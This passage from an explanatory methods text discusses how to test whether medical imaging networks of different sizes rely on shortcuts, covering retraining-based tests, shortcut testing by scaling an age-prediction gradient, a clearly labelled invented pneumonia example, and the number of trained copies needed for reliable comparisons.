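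Later work found that ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed area. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found that ROAR shared ROAD's bias towards blurred maps, and that blurring improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Networks retrained on bird photographs were 62% accurate when a random 90% of individual pixels were missing, but only 5% accurate when the missing area was a single random rectangle.

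A bigger problem for comparing network sizes is that retraining shows only what a new network *could* learn from the remaining pixels. Sourget and colleagues trained new networks on X-rays with a black box over the lungs, and these still had an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs. The images evidently contain other cues, but this experiment doesn't show whether a network trained on uncovered X-rays uses them. Retraining is useful for finding potential shortcuts, and perhaps for learning which of them a small network can pick up.

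### Changing how strongly a network encodes a cue

A patient's age affects the whole X-ray, so it can't be removed by erasing part of the image. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) instead changed the network, adding a second output that predicts age from the same internal features as the diagnosis. During training, they scaled the gradient from this output by a positive number to strengthen the features' encoding of age, or by a negative number to weaken it.

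In one study, researchers trained 125 networks for each dataset, using five random seeds at each of 25 scales. For each network, they measured how well its features predicted age and how much its error rates varied with age, which they call unfairness. If networks that encode less information about age are consistently fairer, the original network was probably using age as a shortcut.

| Diagnosis and cue | Correlation | Evidence of a shortcut |
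|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, age, original data | −0.224 | Weak |
| The same, with a stronger link between age and disease | −0.668 | Strong |
| The same, with ages balanced | 0.116 | None |
| Enlarged heart, race | 0.469 | Clear |
| Acne, age | −0.177 | Not significant |

The signs differ because Brown and colleagues measured the encoding of age by prediction error, which rises as encoding weakens, and the encoding of race by AUC, which falls.

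The experiment also best demonstrates that encoding a cue is different from relying on it. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life after training on the balanced data and 47% after training on the data with the stronger link.

Shortcut testing would be hard to use to rank network sizes. Brown and colleagues say it detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure its strength. It also requires networks of each size that vary widely in how strongly they encode age. A narrow network has fewer values in its last layer, which could make age harder to predict from them even if the diagnosis depended on age as much as in a wider network.

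Daouk, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Glomerular AI*, adapted the method to kidney biopsies from three medical centres. The suspected shortcut was the dye used to stain the tissue, which networks could identify almost perfectly. Making the networks encode the stain more or less strongly had no significant effect on how well they recognised lesions, so the study found no sign of a shortcut. This result would be more convincing if stain and disease were related differently in the test images than in the training images, because relying on a shortcut does not lower accuracy on data similar to the training data.

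The intervention could also disturb the network. Strongly penalising the stain prediction raised uncertainty about the lesion from about 0.06 to 0.5. A gentler method, which pushed the network towards giving all four stains equal probability, left uncertainty at about 0.06. If strong penalties disturb small networks more than large ones, a researcher comparing them could mistake that fragility for reliance on the cue.

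### An invented example

Suppose a researcher trains a small and a large network to recognise pneumonia. The numbers in this example are invented. Each network's scores are rescaled logits, averaged over the same patients, and a score above 0 means "pneumonia".

| Measure | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 90% | 90% |
| Share of saliency on the lesion | 40% | 20% |
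| Score for the original image | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Score after the control edit | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Score after erasing the lesion | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Reliance on the lesion, R | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Fall in score after removing a planted square | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Erasing the lesion affects the large network much more than the small one, and removing the square affects it much less, so the large network in this pair relies more on the disease. Someone looking only at the maps would choose the small network, because it has twice as much saliency on the lesion. Its map might look better because its gradient is smoother, or because the square is small and takes up little of the total saliency.

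Neither network depends entirely on the lesion. After the erasure, the average score is still above 0 for both, corresponding to a pneumonia probability of 88% for the small network and 65% for the large one. The researcher should therefore also report how many diagnoses change and look for whatever evidence remains.

#### What another training run could do

The difference in R is 1.2, but it comes from one copy of each network. If R varies between copies of the same size with a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference between two single copies has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.8, or about 1.1. Even if size had no effect on R, about 29% of such comparisons would then show a difference of 1.2 or more in either direction.

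Variation between seeds can also hide a real difference. If large networks had an R 1.2 higher on average, the small network would still have the higher R in about one of every seven pairs. Testing more patients wouldn't help, because the variation is between networks.

With five copies of each size, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 1.2 either side of the measured difference, so a difference of 1.2 would be barely distinguishable from zero. With 20 copies, the interval would extend about 0.5 either side, so the true difference would probably be between 0.7 and 1.7.

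Scores can vary widely between trained copies of the same model. Gurram and colleagues trained three copies of a model without using erased images or control edits. The copies' scores on the erasure test averaged 0.279, with a standard deviation of 0.107, more than a third of the average. A researcher should estimate this variation in a pilot study before deciding how many copies to train.

### Where maps still help

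Saliency maps are useful for deciding what to edit in the images. Someone looking through many maps might notice a bright corner or a tube and add it to the list of edits. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* does this more systematically by measuring how maps align with suspected shortcuts across a dataset. It describes the result as correlational evidence, so one would still have to edit the images to confirm it.

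The researcher should choose the regions to edit from the maps of both the large and small networks, using images that are not part of the final test. Using only the large network's maps would make the test more likely to detect that network's shortcuts and miss the small one's. The researcher should also include edits that are not based on any map, such as changes in sharpness or brightness.

With 20 copies of each size, one can also test the saliency maps themselves. If saliency on the lesion indicates reliance on it, copies with more saliency there should have a larger R than other copies *of the same size*. If they don't, a difference in saliency between small and large networks is poor evidence of a difference in reliance.

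### Results that would support or refute the claim

Failing to find a significant difference is not enough to show that network size doesn't matter. Jaheen addressed this problem by also testing whether the gap between dense and non-dense breasts was small enough to ignore, which he defined as less than 0.5 bits either way. A test of network size needs a similar margin for R, ideally one that clinicians help choose.

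| Result among networks of equal accuracy | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| As size decreases, R rises steadily and the response to the background and planted cues falls | Supports the claim for this disease and architecture |
| Smaller networks respond more to every edit | Does not support it, because they may just be more sensitive |
| R differs between sizes by less than the margin | Refutes it under these conditions |
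| R is clearly higher in larger networks | Refutes it and suggests the reverse |
| Smaller networks ignore the noise but rely more on the square | Refutes the general claim, because the effect depends on the cue |
| Smaller networks do better only when training upweights the exceptions | Supports a narrower claim about size combined with that training |
| The confidence interval includes both zero and a difference that matters | Settles nothing until there are more trained copies |
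| Smaller networks have more saliency on the lesion but the same R | Refutes the claim and counts against using the maps as evidence for it |
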